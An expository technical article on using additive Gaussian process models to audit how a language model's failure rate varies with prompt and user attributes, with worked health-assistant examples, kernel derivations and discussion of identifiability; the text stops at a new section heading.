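# Additive Gaussian process models of how a language model's failure rate varies with prompt attributes

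## Failure rates, prompt attributes and five independence assumptions

An additive Gaussian process model of failure rates is a statistical model of how often a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, gives unacceptable answers. It expresses the failure rate as the sum of a constant, a contribution from each recorded property of the prompt or its user (such as the language or the kind of request), and a contribution from each pair of properties. It suits auditors who need to know which people and which requests a system serves badly, but who have far too few answers to measure every combination directly. The model's parts are standard statistics, but as of December 2026 no published audit appears to fit such a model to a language model's failures. Audits of language models use simpler additive models, and the nearest work with Gaussian processes concerns classifiers, which are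 programs that sort inputs into categories.

A *failure* is an answer that is unacceptable under the audit's stated rule. The *judge* is the person or model that applies the rule to label each answer. An *attribute* is a recorded property of a prompt or its user, such as language, age group, request type or length. A *cell* is the set of prompts that share one combination of attribute values.

Consider an invented health assistant. An auditor puts to it only questions whose writers need urgent care, and counts a failure whenever the answer does not advise it. The writers are either native speakers or second-language writers, and they ask about either symptoms or medication, which makes four cells with these failure rates:

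| Invented example | Native speakers | Second-language writers |
|---|---|---|
| Symptom questions | 2% | 4% |
| Medication questions | 10% | 15% |

The figures describe no real system. They stand for the true long-run rates in each cell, so sampling error does not come into them.

### A failure rate belongs to a distribution of prompts

The assistant's overall failure rate depends on the share of questions in each cell of the table, as well as on each cell's failure rate. If each of the four cells supplies a quarter of the questions, the overall rate is 7.75%. The rate is about 4% if 70% of the questions are symptom questions from native speakers, 10% are symptom questions from second-language writers, 15% are medication questions from native speakers and 5% are medication questions from second-language writers. At a clinic for recent immigrants, those shares might be 10%, 30%, 10% and 50%,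 and the same assistant would have a rate of 9.9%. In general, an overall failure rate is the weighted sum w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + …, where each p is a cell's failure rate and each w is the share of prompts in that cell.

When the weights describe the distribution of prompts and conditions in actual use, they form an *operational profile*, a term from software reliability engineering. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, builds on that tradition and argues that assessors should state reliability for specified users and conditions rather than for a model in general. Two people can run the same program and experience very different failure rates because one of them sends the inputs that trigger a fault more often. Zhao illustrates this with an older study of nine large IBM software products, in which about a third of the observed faults each surfaced, on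 average, once in 5,000 years. Removing a hundred such faults would lower the failure rate by 0.02 failures a year, whereas removing a single fault that surfaces every five years would lower it by 0.2. For the same reason, prompts that an auditor picks to provoke failures are good for finding faults but a poor guide to how often users encounter them.

*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) defines reliability R(n, π) as the probability that a model fails on none of n future tasks, each drawn independently from an operational profile π. The failure rate p is 1 − R(1, π), and because the draws are independent, R(n, π) = (1 − p)ⁿ. In the invented example, the probability that ten questions all get acceptable answers is 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%, for symptom questions from native speakers and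 0.85¹⁰, or about 20%, for medication questions from second-language writers.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues tested GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, on two sets of reading-comprehension questions. It answered 90.9% correctly on yes/no questions about short passages and 55.2% on multiple-choice questions at high-school level. Its failure rate would therefore be about 13% if yes/no questions made up 90% of use and the rest were multiple-choice, and about 41% if those shares were reversed. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 90% and 84%, so its failure rate would rise only from about 11% to 15%. The researchers chose these mixes for illustration and did not measure actual use.

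Few measured profiles exist, but some sources report parts of one. According to OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026), more than 5% of ChatGPT messages worldwide concern healthcare, over 40 million people ask about it every day, and most health conversations in the United States happen outside clinic hours. These figures each describe one attribute, but a profile needs joint frequencies, such as how many night-time questions are medication questions from second-language writers. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) comes closer by sorting real conversations from four countries of the Global South into twelve intents. Even there, medication questions need their own rule, under which a general question about how a drug works counts as health information, while a question about medication as part of someone's care belongs with condition questions.

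A benchmark also has a profile. *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation* (2026) reports that symptom checks make up 37.5% of the items in the main part of HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark for health AI, and medication information makes up 19.8%. An auditor who weighted the invented rates for native speakers in that ratio would report a failure rate of 4.8%, compared with 6% for equal numbers of symptom and medication questions.

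ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026, is a real counterpart to the invented assistant, and its measured failure rate depends heavily on which cases are tested. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) wrote 60 patient descriptions for *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* and submitted each in 16 versions that varied the patient's race and sex, obstacles to getting care, and whether friends or family played the symptoms down. In 33 of its 64 answers to clear emergencies (52%), the tool advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours when the patient should have gone to an emergency department. Those 64 answers covered only two conditions, a severe asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous complication of diabetes), and 28 of the 33 failures involved asthma. The tool made no such error in a supplementary set of 128 answers about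 textbook emergencies such as stroke. Pooling the two sets gives a failure rate of 17%. Whether 52% or 17% is closer to what users experience depends on how often they ask about each kind of emergency, which the test was not designed to measure.

The failure rate also depends on the judge and on the rule for what counts as a failure. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) computes failure probabilities under three nested rules. The narrowest counts only harmful answers, a broader one adds answers in which the model did not refuse, and the broadest also adds gibberish. Each addition can only raise the rate and the number of incidents an operator should expect from a given volume of use.

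The answer format had a similar influence in the emergency cases. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) gave the four emergency descriptions behind the 52% figure to six other models. When the models had to pick a letter from A to D, as in the original test, they recommended too little urgency in 17% of answers. When the descriptions were rewritten as patient-style messages, the figure was 50% for free-text answers and 21% for single-letter answers. In every free-text failure, the model recommended same-day care, which the two language models acting as judges scored as "within 24–48 hours" because they had to use a four-point scale. The format may also have changed what the models recommended, and the experiment cannot fully separate this from the effect of the scoring. A failure rate is hard to interpret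 without the prompts, the answer format, the rule for counting failures and the judge.

### Why counting cell by cell breaks down

We can find out whom a model fails by counting failures in each cell, meaning each combination of attribute values. This works well with four cells, but six attributes with five values each make 5⁶ = 15,625 cells, and 200 answers per cell would require about 3.1 million answers. Even with 200 answers, the estimate for each cell would be imprecise. If a cell's true failure rate were 5%, we would expect about ten failures and a 95% interval from roughly 2% to 8%.

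Real data are also spread unevenly across subgroups. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) describes an evaluation set of 5,000 diabetes patients, of whom 2,689 are women, 620 are women over 80, and six are Hispanic women over 80. Gender, age and ethnicity combine into only 32 subgroups, yet eight have fewer than ten patients and nearly half have fewer than 25. Analysts commonly drop such groups or merge them into "other", so the people an audit has the least data on no longer appear separately in the results. The ChatGPT Health study had the same problem with 960 answers. Undertriage was 17.0% for Black patients and 14.3% for white patients, but Ramaswamy and colleagues could not rule out a true difference anywhere from about −8 to +14 percentage points.

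Questions about one or two attributes at a time need far fewer answers. Suppose an auditor spreads 20,000 answers over the six attributes so that all combinations of values for any two attributes appear equally often. A full cell then holds 1.3 answers on average, too few to estimate its failure rate separately. But any two attributes have only 25 combinations of values, so each combination gets 800 answers, and each single value gets 4,000. A model with a constant, one effect for each attribute and one for each pair has 265 free quantities to estimate, against 15,625 for separate cell rates. To estimate a full cell's rate from pairwise averages, the auditor has to assume that interactions among three or more attributes are small.

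A *main effect* is the part of the variation that depends on one attribute alone, averaged over the others. In the invented example, with equal weight on each cell, the average failure rate is 6% for native speakers and 9.5% for second-language writers, a difference of 3.5 points. The weights form the *reference distribution*, the distribution of attributes over which the auditor averages and centres effects. An *interaction* is the amount by which the effect of a combination of attributes differs from the sum of their main effects, on a stated scale. Second-language writing adds 2 points to the failure rate for symptom questions and 5 points for medication questions, so the two attributes interact on the percentage-point scale.

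The model fails most often on medication questions from second-language writers. Its failure rate in this cell is 15%, which is 7.25 percentage points above the overall average of 7.75%. The two main effects account for 6.5 of those points, 4.75 for medication and 1.75 for second-language writing, and the remaining 0.75 comes from the combination. An auditor who looks only for cells far from the average would mistake this one for a special problem of the combination. *LLM GerryMandering* (2026) attributes this mistake to audits without an additive baseline.

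Some real interactions are much larger. *Implicit Geographic Inference in LLM Medical Triage* (Wong, 2026) describes the same neurological symptoms to Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash in six languages. The model recommended an emergency room in 30% of its answers in English and Arabic, and in none of its answers in Japanese or Hindi. Adding a sentence that placed the patient in the United States had a much larger effect in Chinese, where the rate rose from 20% to 97%, than in English, where it rose from 30% to 40%. The experiment used one model, one set of symptoms and 30 answers per condition. It also had no agreed right answer, so these percentages measure how often the model recommended an emergency room, not how often it failed.

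To estimate many effects from little data, an auditor has to use data from related cells to estimate each one. Herlihy and colleagues do this with a regression that pools data across groups sharing an attribute and pulls estimates based on few answers towards simpler ones. Another way is to use a *Gaussian process* (GP), a probability distribution over functions under which the values at any finite set of inputs are jointly normal. Here the inputs are combinations of attributes, and the function gives the failure rate, usually transformed because normally distributed values aren't confined to the range from 0 to 1. Before seeing data, the auditor uses the GP to express which patterns of failure are plausible. The data then narrow these down, giving an estimate and its uncertainty for every cell, including those with no answers.

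The *kernel* is the function that sets how strongly the GP's values at two inputs vary together. Under a typical kernel for prompt length, the failure rates at 200 and 220 words are strongly correlated, while those at 200 and 2,000 words are nearly independent. Failures at 200 words therefore raise the estimate at 220 words but barely change the one at 2,000. An additive kernel is a sum of such functions, one for each attribute and one for each pair, and the resulting GP is a sum of *components*: the constant, the main effects and the interactions.

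The closest precedent is *Active Assessment of Prediction Services as Accuracy Surface Over Attribute Combinations* (Piratla, Chakrabarty and Sarawagi, 2021), which uses GPs to estimate a classifier's accuracy in every cell but does not make them additive. A simple GP estimated uncertainty poorly because it did not account for the number of observations in each cell. The paper therefore adds a second GP for the uncertainty in each cell and pools sparse cells. Across four classifiers, the full method cut the average squared error by about 80% relative to existing methods. Its kernel compares whole combinations of attributes, so it produces a smooth surface of accuracies from which an auditor cannot read off the separate effect of one attribute, such as a speaker's gender.

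### Five meanings of "independent"

Writers on these methods use the word "independent" for quite different things, sometimes within one paper. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, for example, treat successive tasks as independent trials, and also treat coding and law as independent domains, in the sense that failures in one do not change an assessor's beliefs about the other. In an additive GP model of failure rates the word can refer to any of five assumptions:

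1. **Components are independent in the prior.** Before any data arrive, knowledge of one component, such as the main effect of language, would not change the auditor's beliefs about another, such as the main effect of request type.
2. **Effects add.** On the chosen scale, the value for every cell is the sum of the components in the model, with nothing left over for combinations that the model omits.
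3. **Attributes are independent in the reference distribution.** In the distribution over which the auditor averages and centres effects, each attribute has the same frequencies whatever the values of the others.
4. **Answers are independent given the attributes.** For an auditor who already knows the true failure rate of every cell, a failure on one prompt carries no further information about whether the model will fail on another.
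5. **Errors in labels and in attribute cues do not depend on the attributes.** The judge mislabels answers, and whoever infers attributes from cues in the prompt misreads them, at the same rates in every cell.

These assumptions can fail separately. For example, an auditor who writes equal numbers of prompts for every cell makes the attributes independent by design. But if all the Hindi prompts are translations of the same forty questions, the answers may still be dependent, and a judge who reads Hindi poorly will still mislabel more of them. Zhao points out that more observations reduce sampling uncertainty under the model but do not correct a biased judge, an unrepresentative profile or a mistaken assumption of independence.

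## Additive kernels and the effects they estimate

An additive GP model gives each component its own GP prior and adds the components up on a transformed scale. The usual choice is the *logit*, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the failure rate. For a prompt with attributes x = (x₁, x₂, …), the model is

f(x) = f₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f₁₂(x₁, x₂) + …

Here f(x) is the logit of the failure rate and f₀ is the constant. If x₁ is the prompt's language and x₂ is its request type, f₁ and f₂ are their separate effects and f₁₂ is their interaction.

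### From separate effects to one kernel

Before seeing any data, the auditor gives every component a mean of zero and a kernel, and assumes that the components are independent of one another. The covariance of a sum of independent quantities is the sum of their covariances, so the values of f at two prompts x and x′ have covariance

k(x, x′) = k₀ + k₁(x₁, x₁′) + k₂(x₂, x₂′) + … + k₁₂(x, x′) + …

A sum of independent normal variables is normal, so the function f is a GP with kernel k. Ordinary GP software can therefore fit all the components at once.

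For an interaction, the auditor multiplies the kernels of the two attributes: k₁₂(x, x′) = k₁(x₁, x₁′) × k₂(x₂, x₂′). The product is large only when the two prompts are alike in both attributes. Expanding (1 + k₁)(1 + k₂) gives 1 + k₁ + k₂ + k₁k₂, whose terms correspond to a constant, two main effects and their interaction. *Hierarchical additive interaction modelling with Gaussian process prior and its efficient implementation* (2023) calls this an ANOVA decomposition kernel and follows the common practice of including an interaction only with its main effects.

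In the invented health assistant, let the four components have prior variances v₀ (constant), v_L (language), v_T (request type) and v_LT (interaction), and let different values of an attribute have independent effects. The kernel then links native speakers' symptom questions to each of the four cells as follows:

| Cell | Shared with native speakers' symptom questions | Prior covariance |
|---|---|---|
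| Native speakers, symptoms | Language and request type | v₀ + v_L + v_T + v_LT |
| Native speakers, medication | Language | v₀ + v_L |
| Second-language writers, symptoms | Request type | v₀ + v_T |
| Second-language writers, medication | Neither | v₀ |

The next step is to estimate a single component from data. Let X be the attribute combinations that the auditor has tested, y the observed logits, s² the variance of the noise in each, and K the matrix of kernel values between all pairs of tested combinations. The covariance matrix of the observations is K + s²I, where I is the identity matrix. The covariance between the observations and component j at a prompt x is k_j(x, X), because the noise and the other components are independent of f_j. The standard rule for conditioning one normal variable on others then gives the posterior mean:

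E[f_j(x) | y] = k_j(x, X)(K + s²I)⁻¹y

The factor (K + s²I)⁻¹y is the same for every component, and only k_j changes. The sum of the component means is the estimate for the whole cell.

Suppose the auditor has measured all four cells, and the observed logits happen to equal the true ones. Averaged over the two request types, the logit for second-language writers is 0.59 higher than for native speakers. With a prior variance of 0.5 for each language effect, 0.01 for each interaction and a noise variance of 0.1, the formula multiplies this difference by 2 × 0.5/(2 × 0.5 + 0.01 + 0.1), or 0.90, and gives an estimate of 0.53. Having less data increases the noise variance and moves the estimate closer to zero. With a noise variance of 1, the estimate would be 0.29.

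The formula is exact only for normally distributed errors. For a cell with n answers and failure rate p, the noise variance of the observed logit is about 1/(np(1 − p)). The normal approximation is reasonable when the cell has hundreds of answers and a fair number of failures. A cell with no failures has an infinite observed logit, so with sparse data the auditor has to model the yes/no outcomes directly. The posterior then has no closed formula, and software approximates it.

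### Kernels for ordered and unordered attributes

Prompt length is a continuous attribute, and a common kernel for it is the squared exponential, σ² exp(−(x − x′)²/(2ℓ²)). The variance σ² controls how large the effect of length can be, and the length-scale ℓ controls how quickly it can change. If x is the natural logarithm of the word count and ℓ is 1, the effect at 200 words has a correlation of 0.995 with the effect at 220 words and 0.07 with the effect at 2,000 words. The Matérn family of kernels gives similar correlations but allows rougher curves. The auditor usually sets σ² and ℓ to the values that make the observed results most probable.

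Multiplying a kernel for length by one for language gives each language its own departure from the common length curve. If long prompts raise the failure rate only in Hindi, the common curve stays fairly flat and the Hindi departure rises with length.

For attributes with a limited number of values, a kernel is a table of covariances. In *Group kernels for Gaussian process metamodels with categorical inputs*, Roustant, Padonou and colleagues (2018) describe the main choices. For an ordered attribute such as age group, they place the values along a line, with gaps estimated from the data, and apply a continuous kernel to the positions. For an unordered attribute such as language, the simplest table has one variance v for every value and one covariance c for every pair of different values. This treats Spanish and Portuguese as no more alike than Spanish and Korean, which is a serious limitation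 when an attribute has many values. In a nuclear waste simulation where one input, atomic number, had more than 90 values, Roustant and colleagues grouped the values. An auditor could group languages by family or script in the same way.

### When the model is an ordinary random-effects regression

With unordered attributes, the GP turns out to be a much older model. Let the effect of language u be μ + λ_u, where μ is common to all languages and has variance c, and each λ_u is an independent draw with variance v − c. The effect of any one language then has variance v, and the effects of any two have covariance c. This is exactly the simple covariance table above, as Roustant and colleagues show. (They also cover negative values of c, which arise when the language effects must average zero.)

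The same holds for interactions. If each kernel is 1 for equal values and 0 for different ones, the product of two kernels is 1 only when both attributes match, so every combination gets its own independent effect. The result is a logistic regression with a random effect for each language, each request type and each combination of the two. Statisticians have fitted such regressions for decades, and the GP formulation gives the same posterior if the priors are the same. When all the attributes are unordered, the GP is therefore just another way of writing the regression. This includes the grouped kernels, which correspond to a regression with nested group and value effects.

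The GP helps with ordered and continuous attributes because it shares information between neighbouring values. Gao, Kennedy and colleagues (2019) measured this benefit in simulated opinion surveys in *Improving multilevel regression and poststratification with structured priors*. They divided respondents into 12 age groups and compared independent age effects with two priors that tie each group to its neighbour, which they describe as discrete approximations to GPs. In samples of 100 people with too many older adults, the stronger prior (a random walk from one age group to the next) cut the bias for middle-aged people by nearly 10 percentage points. In samples of 1,000, the gains were mostly a few points.

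Gao and colleagues found no significant difference between the priors when there were only three or six age groups. The number of groups needed to see a difference will vary from problem to problem, but this result suggests that an auditor with five broad age bands should expect little benefit from a GP. A GP is better suited to age in years or prompt length in words. Assuming an order that doesn't exist seems to do little harm if the prior also allows independent effects. In a second simulation with 52 areas of Massachusetts, a spatial prior of this kind gave nearly the same estimates as a prior with only independent effects when the true effects had no spatial pattern.

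### Interactions of every order

The best-known version of the model comes from *Additive Gaussian Processes* (Duvenaud, Nickisch and Rasmussen, 2011). It includes interactions among any number of inputs, up to all of them at once, and gives each order a single variance: σ₁² for main effects, σ₂² for pairs, σ₃² for triples, and so on. With D inputs, the kernel has 2^D − 1 terms (63 for six attributes, more than a billion for thirty) but only D such variances to learn.

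To avoid adding the terms one by one, Duvenaud and colleagues used the Newton–Girard formulae, a classical result about sums of products. For two given prompts, let z₁, …, z_D be the values of the one-attribute kernels, and let s_m be the sum of their m-th powers. If e₀ = 1, the sum of all products of n different z's is

e_n = (1/n)(e_{n−1}s₁ − e_{n−2}s₂ + e_{n−3}s₃ − …)

Suppose two prompts agree on four of six attributes, and each kernel is 1 for agreement and 0 otherwise. Then s₁ and s₂ are both 4, e₁ is 4, and e₂ is (4 × 4 − 4)/2 = 6, which is the number of pairs of attributes on which the prompts agree. The computation grows with D² instead of 2^D. An auditor who stops at pairs hardly needs this shortcut, since six attributes have only 6 main effects and 15 pairs. It may also be better to give each pair its own variance, because a single σ₂² would apply both to a strong interaction between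 language and request type and to the fourteen other interactions, which may be close to zero.

One of their experiments shows why additivity is useful when data are incomplete. They generated a surface by adding two sine waves, one along each axis, and fitted the models to points from a small L-shaped region. The surface had a peak far from all the points. The additive GP recovered both waves and predicted the peak, because each arm of the L covered one of the waves. A standard GP, whose kernel multiplies over all inputs, needs data near the peak to predict it. An auditor often has L-shaped data too, such as results for every request type in English and for one request type in every language.

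The benchmark results were more mixed. In predicting the strength of concrete, the additive GP had a squared error of 0.089, compared with 0.157 for the standard GP and 0.149 for a GP with main effects only. On housing prices it did slightly worse than the standard GP, with 0.102 against 0.092. Duvenaud and colleagues report that the additive GP never did significantly worse than any other model they tried. Their six tests with yes/no outcomes are more relevant to an auditor, and higher-order interactions helped little on them. The GP with main effects only had a lower average error rate than the full additive GP on four of the six data sets, and plain logistic regression did best at predicting heart disease. The paper's estimates of how much variation belongs to each order are less reliable, because its components are not centred and one can absorb variation that belongs to another. *Additive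 Gaussian Processes Revisited* (2022) discusses kernels constrained to keep the components from overlapping.

### Independent before the data, dependent after them

The model assumes that its components are independent in the prior, but additivity does not require this. Durrande, Ginsbourger and Roustant (2011), in *Additive Covariance Kernels for High-Dimensional Gaussian Process Modeling*, point out that the sum of two correlated GPs, one for each input, is also additive. The kernel of the sum then contains extra terms for the covariance between the two GPs. Leaving these terms out is a modelling choice, and it would be wrong if, for example, the auditor believed that whatever makes a language model weak in some languages also makes it weak on some request types.

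Even when the assumption is right, it stops holding as soon as data arrive. The conditioning rule that gave the posterior mean also gives the posterior covariance between component i at x and component j at x′. It is their prior covariance, which is zero, minus a correction for what the data revealed:

Cov(f_i(x), f_j(x′) | y) = −k_i(x, X)(K + s²I)⁻¹k_j(X, x′)

This covariance is usually nonzero, because every observation measures a sum of components. If the sum is known and one component is higher than expected, another must be lower.

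Suppose a badly planned audit of the health assistant tests only symptom questions from native speakers and medication questions from second-language writers, and measures the failure rate in each cell exactly. The logits of the two rates differ by 2.16. Let a be the effect of changing the language group and b the effect of changing the request type, with no interaction and independent priors of mean 0 and variance 1. The data determine only the sum, a + b = 2.16. Each effect has posterior mean 1.08 and variance ½, with a 95% interval from about −0.3 to 2.5, and the covariance between them is −½.

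Both intervals include zero. An auditor who read them separately might report that neither attribute clearly matters, although together they raise the odds of failure almost ninefold. Adding the two variances as if the effects were still independent gives a variance of 1 for a + b, but the correct variance is ½ + ½ − 2 × ½ = 0. More generally, the posterior mean splits into a sum over components but the posterior variance does not, as Binois and Picheny (2026) note in *Combining additivity and active subspaces for high-dimensional Gaussian process modeling*.

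Some of this dependence comes only from how the model is written. Adding 1 to every language effect and subtracting 1 from every request-type effect leaves the sum in every cell unchanged, so the data cannot determine the level of either. Durrande and colleagues found that this made the intervals around single effects wide, and that centring each effect on its average gave much more useful intervals. Centring would not help with the two-cell audit, because the language group and the request type always changed together. The safe procedure is to draw complete sets of components from the joint posterior, compute the quantity of interest (such as the difference between two cells) in each draw, and take the interval from those results.

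There is also some evidence against treating main effects and interactions as independent in the prior. Volfovsky and Hoff (2012), in *Hierarchical array priors for ANOVA decompositions of cross-classified data*, examined how much carbohydrate, sugar and fibre American men ate, by age, ethnicity and education. Groups with similar main effects also tended to have similar interactions. Neighbouring age groups were similar in both, as were neighbouring levels of education. So if men in their forties and fifties eat alike on average, it is reasonable to expect education to affect their diets in similar ways.

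Volfovsky and Hoff built this into their prior by learning one table of similarities for each attribute and using it for both main effects and interactions. In their simulations, this prior beat standard estimators when the pattern was present and did about as well as a purely additive model when there were no interactions. A GP with product kernels works similarly, because k₁ appears in both the main effect and k₁ × k₂. If the data on main effects show that failure rates change slowly with age, the estimated length-scale for age grows, and its interactions become smoother too. The components are therefore independent only if the auditor already knows the variances and length-scales.

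### Predicting a cell nobody has tested

The smallest L-shaped data set has three cells. Suppose the auditor of the health assistant has measured three failure rates without error: 2% for symptom questions from native speakers, 4% for symptom questions from second-language writers, and 10% for medication questions from native speakers. Nobody has tested medication questions from second-language writers, for which the true rate is 15%.

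The three measured cells have logits z₁, z₂ and z₃, in that order, and the missing cell has logit z₄. In a model with main effects only, the change in logit from native speakers to second-language writers is the same for both request types, so z₄ = z₂ + z₃ − z₁. This comes to −3.18 − 2.20 + 3.89 = −1.48, or a failure rate of 18.5%. The prediction is off by 3.5 percentage points, but its posterior variance is exactly zero, even though the cell has no data.

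Durrande and colleagues derived this property for three corners of a rectangle. It can be an advantage in their field, which approximates slow computer simulations, because an additive simulation needs no fourth run. In an audit it is a hazard, because an algorithm that sends each new batch of prompts to the most uncertain cell would never choose the fourth cell. Binois and Picheny raise a similar concern about optimisation algorithms, and add that the variance is no longer zero when the observations contain noise.

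Collecting more data from the three tested cells would make the auditor more confident in the main-effects model's estimate for the fourth without correcting it. If the observed rates matched the true ones, 200 answers in each tested cell would give a 95% interval of about 6% to 45% for the fourth cell's failure rate. With 20,000 answers in each, the interval would be 16.6% to 20.5%, which excludes the true rate.

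The remedy is to include an interaction. Let each cell have an independent deviation d with variance t², in addition to the main effects, and let the main effects have such large prior variances that the data alone determine them. Since the main effects cancel out, the error of the additive prediction is

z₄ − (z₂ + z₃ − z₁) = d₄ − d₂ − d₃ + d₁

The three measured logits carry no information about the deviations, because the main effects can absorb any values. The four deviations are independent, so the variance of the error is 4t². The best prediction is still 18.5%, but the interval around it now depends on t:

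| Standard deviation t of each cell's deviation | Standard deviation of the predicted logit | 95% interval for the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (main effects only) | 0 | 18.5% exactly |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 13% to 25% |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 8% to 38% |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 3% to 62% |

All three intervals that allow for an interaction contain the true rate of 15%, but the auditor cannot estimate t from three cells, so the width of each interval comes entirely from the prior. A larger table makes it possible to estimate t. If an auditor has measured 24 of the 25 cells formed by five languages and five request types, the additive part has nine parameters, which leaves fifteen degrees of freedom for estimating t. The variance for the missing cell also falls from 4t² to 25/16 × t², or about 1.6t², because more cells contribute to the estimates of the main effects. Neither calculation protects against an untested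 cell that is unlike all the others, so the auditor should test any combination where failures would be dangerous.

### Does a smooth surface hide distinct failures?

Some researchers, including Long (2026) in *Embracing Ambiguity*, object to GPs in safety evaluation because a smooth surface may blur different kinds of failure into one average. Long proposes a dependent Dirichlet process mixture instead. Every answer comes from one of several harm types, each with its own distribution of harm scores, and the probability of each type varies with the prompt, the user group and the sampling settings (such as temperature, which controls how random the model's answers are). "Stick-breaking" sets these probabilities by assigning the first type a share of a stick of length one, the second a share of what is left, and so on.

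Long compared the mixture with a GP on synthetic data with three harm types. The GP followed the smooth trends but missed the separate types and often underestimated the risk of the worst outcomes. Long gives no error figures for this comparison, and the data came from a mixture of the same general form as the model that did best. The comparison therefore shows that the problem can occur, but not how common it is in real models.

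A GP user has a good answer when the outcome is a yes/no failure, because the failure rate then fully describes the outcome's distribution for any given combination of attributes. An average harm score doesn't, since scores can cluster around 0.1 and 0.9 and average 0.5 with few scores near it. If type k occurs with probability π_k(x) and leads to failure with probability θ_k, the failure rate is π₁(x)θ₁ + π₂(x)θ₂ + …, and a GP on the logit scale can represent that as well as it can represent any other function. Long's model may also use GP kernels to set how the π's vary, in which case it makes a similar smoothness assumption.

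The objection still partly holds within a cell. Suppose that 10% of the medication questions in a cell mention an unusual drug and fail 90% of the time, while the rest fail 2% of the time. The cell's failure rate is 10.8%, and a GP can estimate it correctly without showing that a tenth of the questions almost always fail. To discover this, the auditor would have to read the failures, notice the unusual drugs and record them as a new attribute. With repeated answers to each question, a mixture model might reveal the two groups, but someone would still have to find out what distinguishes them.

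Failures can also be blurred across cells in two ways. If failures jump once a prompt exceeds a certain length, a squared exponential kernel turns the step into a ramp. A rougher kernel, or separate kernels on either side of a suspected threshold, reduces this blurring. For unordered attributes there is no smoothing between neighbours, but leaving out an interaction still spreads a local failure to other cells. Suppose the logit of one cell in the earlier table of five languages and five request types rises by d. A main-effects model fitted equally to all cells gives that cell only 36% of d and gives 16% of d to each of the eight other cells in the same row or column, so it overestimates their failure rates.

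Researchers can test whether similarity between prompts is informative about failure. In *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, Broadwater and Broadwater (2026) gave 5,694 safety-test prompts to two small language models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3n E4B, five times each. In a separate test, they ran every prompt 150 times to see how many of the prompts that had not failed in the first test could still fail. For Qwen, 16% of these prompts failed at least once. Among the tenth closest in meaning to prompts that had already failed, the share was 2.4 times as high, and for Gemma it was 1.7 times as high. Failures therefore cluster among similar prompts, as a GP assumes, but the result does not rule out sharp boundaries inside those clusters.

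*ProEval* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind project, uses GPs with this kind of similarity to predict how language models will score on individual test questions. One version measures similarity by the meaning of the questions. Another learns it from the results of earlier models, so that two questions count as similar if models tended to fail both, however different the wording. *ProEval* needed 8 to 65 times fewer test questions than competing methods to estimate a model's average score to within 1%. Its kernels are not additive over attributes, so it can show which questions a model is likely to fail but not how much the user's language contributed to the failures.

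Recorded attributes are a cruder measure of similarity than meaning, and an auditor should not assume that their effects carry over from one model to another. When Broadwater and Broadwater ranked the apparently safe prompts by length, the longest tenth contained 1.64 times the average share of hidden failures for Gemma but 0.82 times for Qwen. A GP can fit either pattern because its prior does not favour rising or falling curves.

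## Making main effects and interactions unique

An additive model can estimate the failure rate of every cell correctly and still leave the individual effects undetermined, because many sets of components have the same sum. An auditor who wants to report how much second-language writing raises the failure rate therefore needs a rule for dividing the sum among the components.

### Different components, same failure rates

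The invented health assistant shows the problem. Each column below gives a different set of components, in percentage points, for the same four failure rates:

| Component | Measured from native speakers' symptom questions | Measured from second-language medication questions | Measured from the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 2 | 15 | 7.75 |
| Native speakers | 0 | −5 | −1.75 |
| Second-language writers | +2 | 0 | +1.75 |
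| Symptom questions | 0 | −11 | −4.75 |
| Medication questions | +8 | 0 | +4.75 |
| Interaction | +3 for second-language medication questions, 0 elsewhere | +3 for native speakers' symptom questions, 0 elsewhere | +0.75 for these two cells, −0.75 for the other two |

The gap between the language groups is 2 points for symptom questions, 5 points for medication questions and 3.5 points on average. All three figures are correct, but reporting one of them as "the effect of language" without saying which is ambiguous. One can even set the constant and both main effects to zero and put all four failure rates into the interaction.

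Lengerich, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA*, show that this freedom can make one function look like several contradictory ones. Their examples are the logical operations AND and OR. Applied to failures, one model might fail only when a prompt is both long and in Hindi (AND), and another whenever a prompt is long or in Hindi (OR). If all four combinations are equally common and we measure effects from the average, both models have main effects of ±25 points and an interaction of ±25 points. They differ only in the sign of the interaction and in the average failure rate, which is 25% for the first model and 75% for the second.

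Continuous attributes have the same problem. The expression x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂ can be read as two main effects and an interaction, but it equals (x₁ + 1)(x₂ + 1) − 1, which can be read as an interaction and a constant. Lengerich and colleagues trained additive models with interactions on several real data sets, then imposed a uniqueness rule. The predictions stayed the same, but some of the new effects contradicted the original ones.

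A GP always produces some division of the sum, because its prior makes some divisions more plausible than others. The division then depends on the kernel's variances and length-scales, and the software has to estimate those from the same data. In *Additive Gaussian Processes Revisited*, Lu, Boukouvalas and Hensman tested how well this works. They drew x₁ and x₂ uniformly between −1 and 1, and generated outputs from

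x₁² − 2x₂ + cos(3x₁)sin(5x₂)

with a little noise. They then fitted the additive GP of Duvenaud and colleagues nine times from different starting values and ended up with three different solutions. In one of them, the interaction had absorbed both the parabola in x₁ and the straight line in x₂, and the intervals around the main effects were wide. Elsewhere, the main effects had absorbed part of the interaction. After the researchers added a constraint that makes the components unique, all nine runs reached the same solution, with the right shapes and narrower intervals.

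The estimated parabola still sat slightly below the true one, as expected, because x₁² averages ⅓ over the interval and the constraint moves that average into the constant. The last term in the formula, the interaction, also contains a small main effect of x₂, about 0.05 sin(5x₂), because cos(3x₁) averages about 0.05 over the interval.

### Functional ANOVA and Sobol indices

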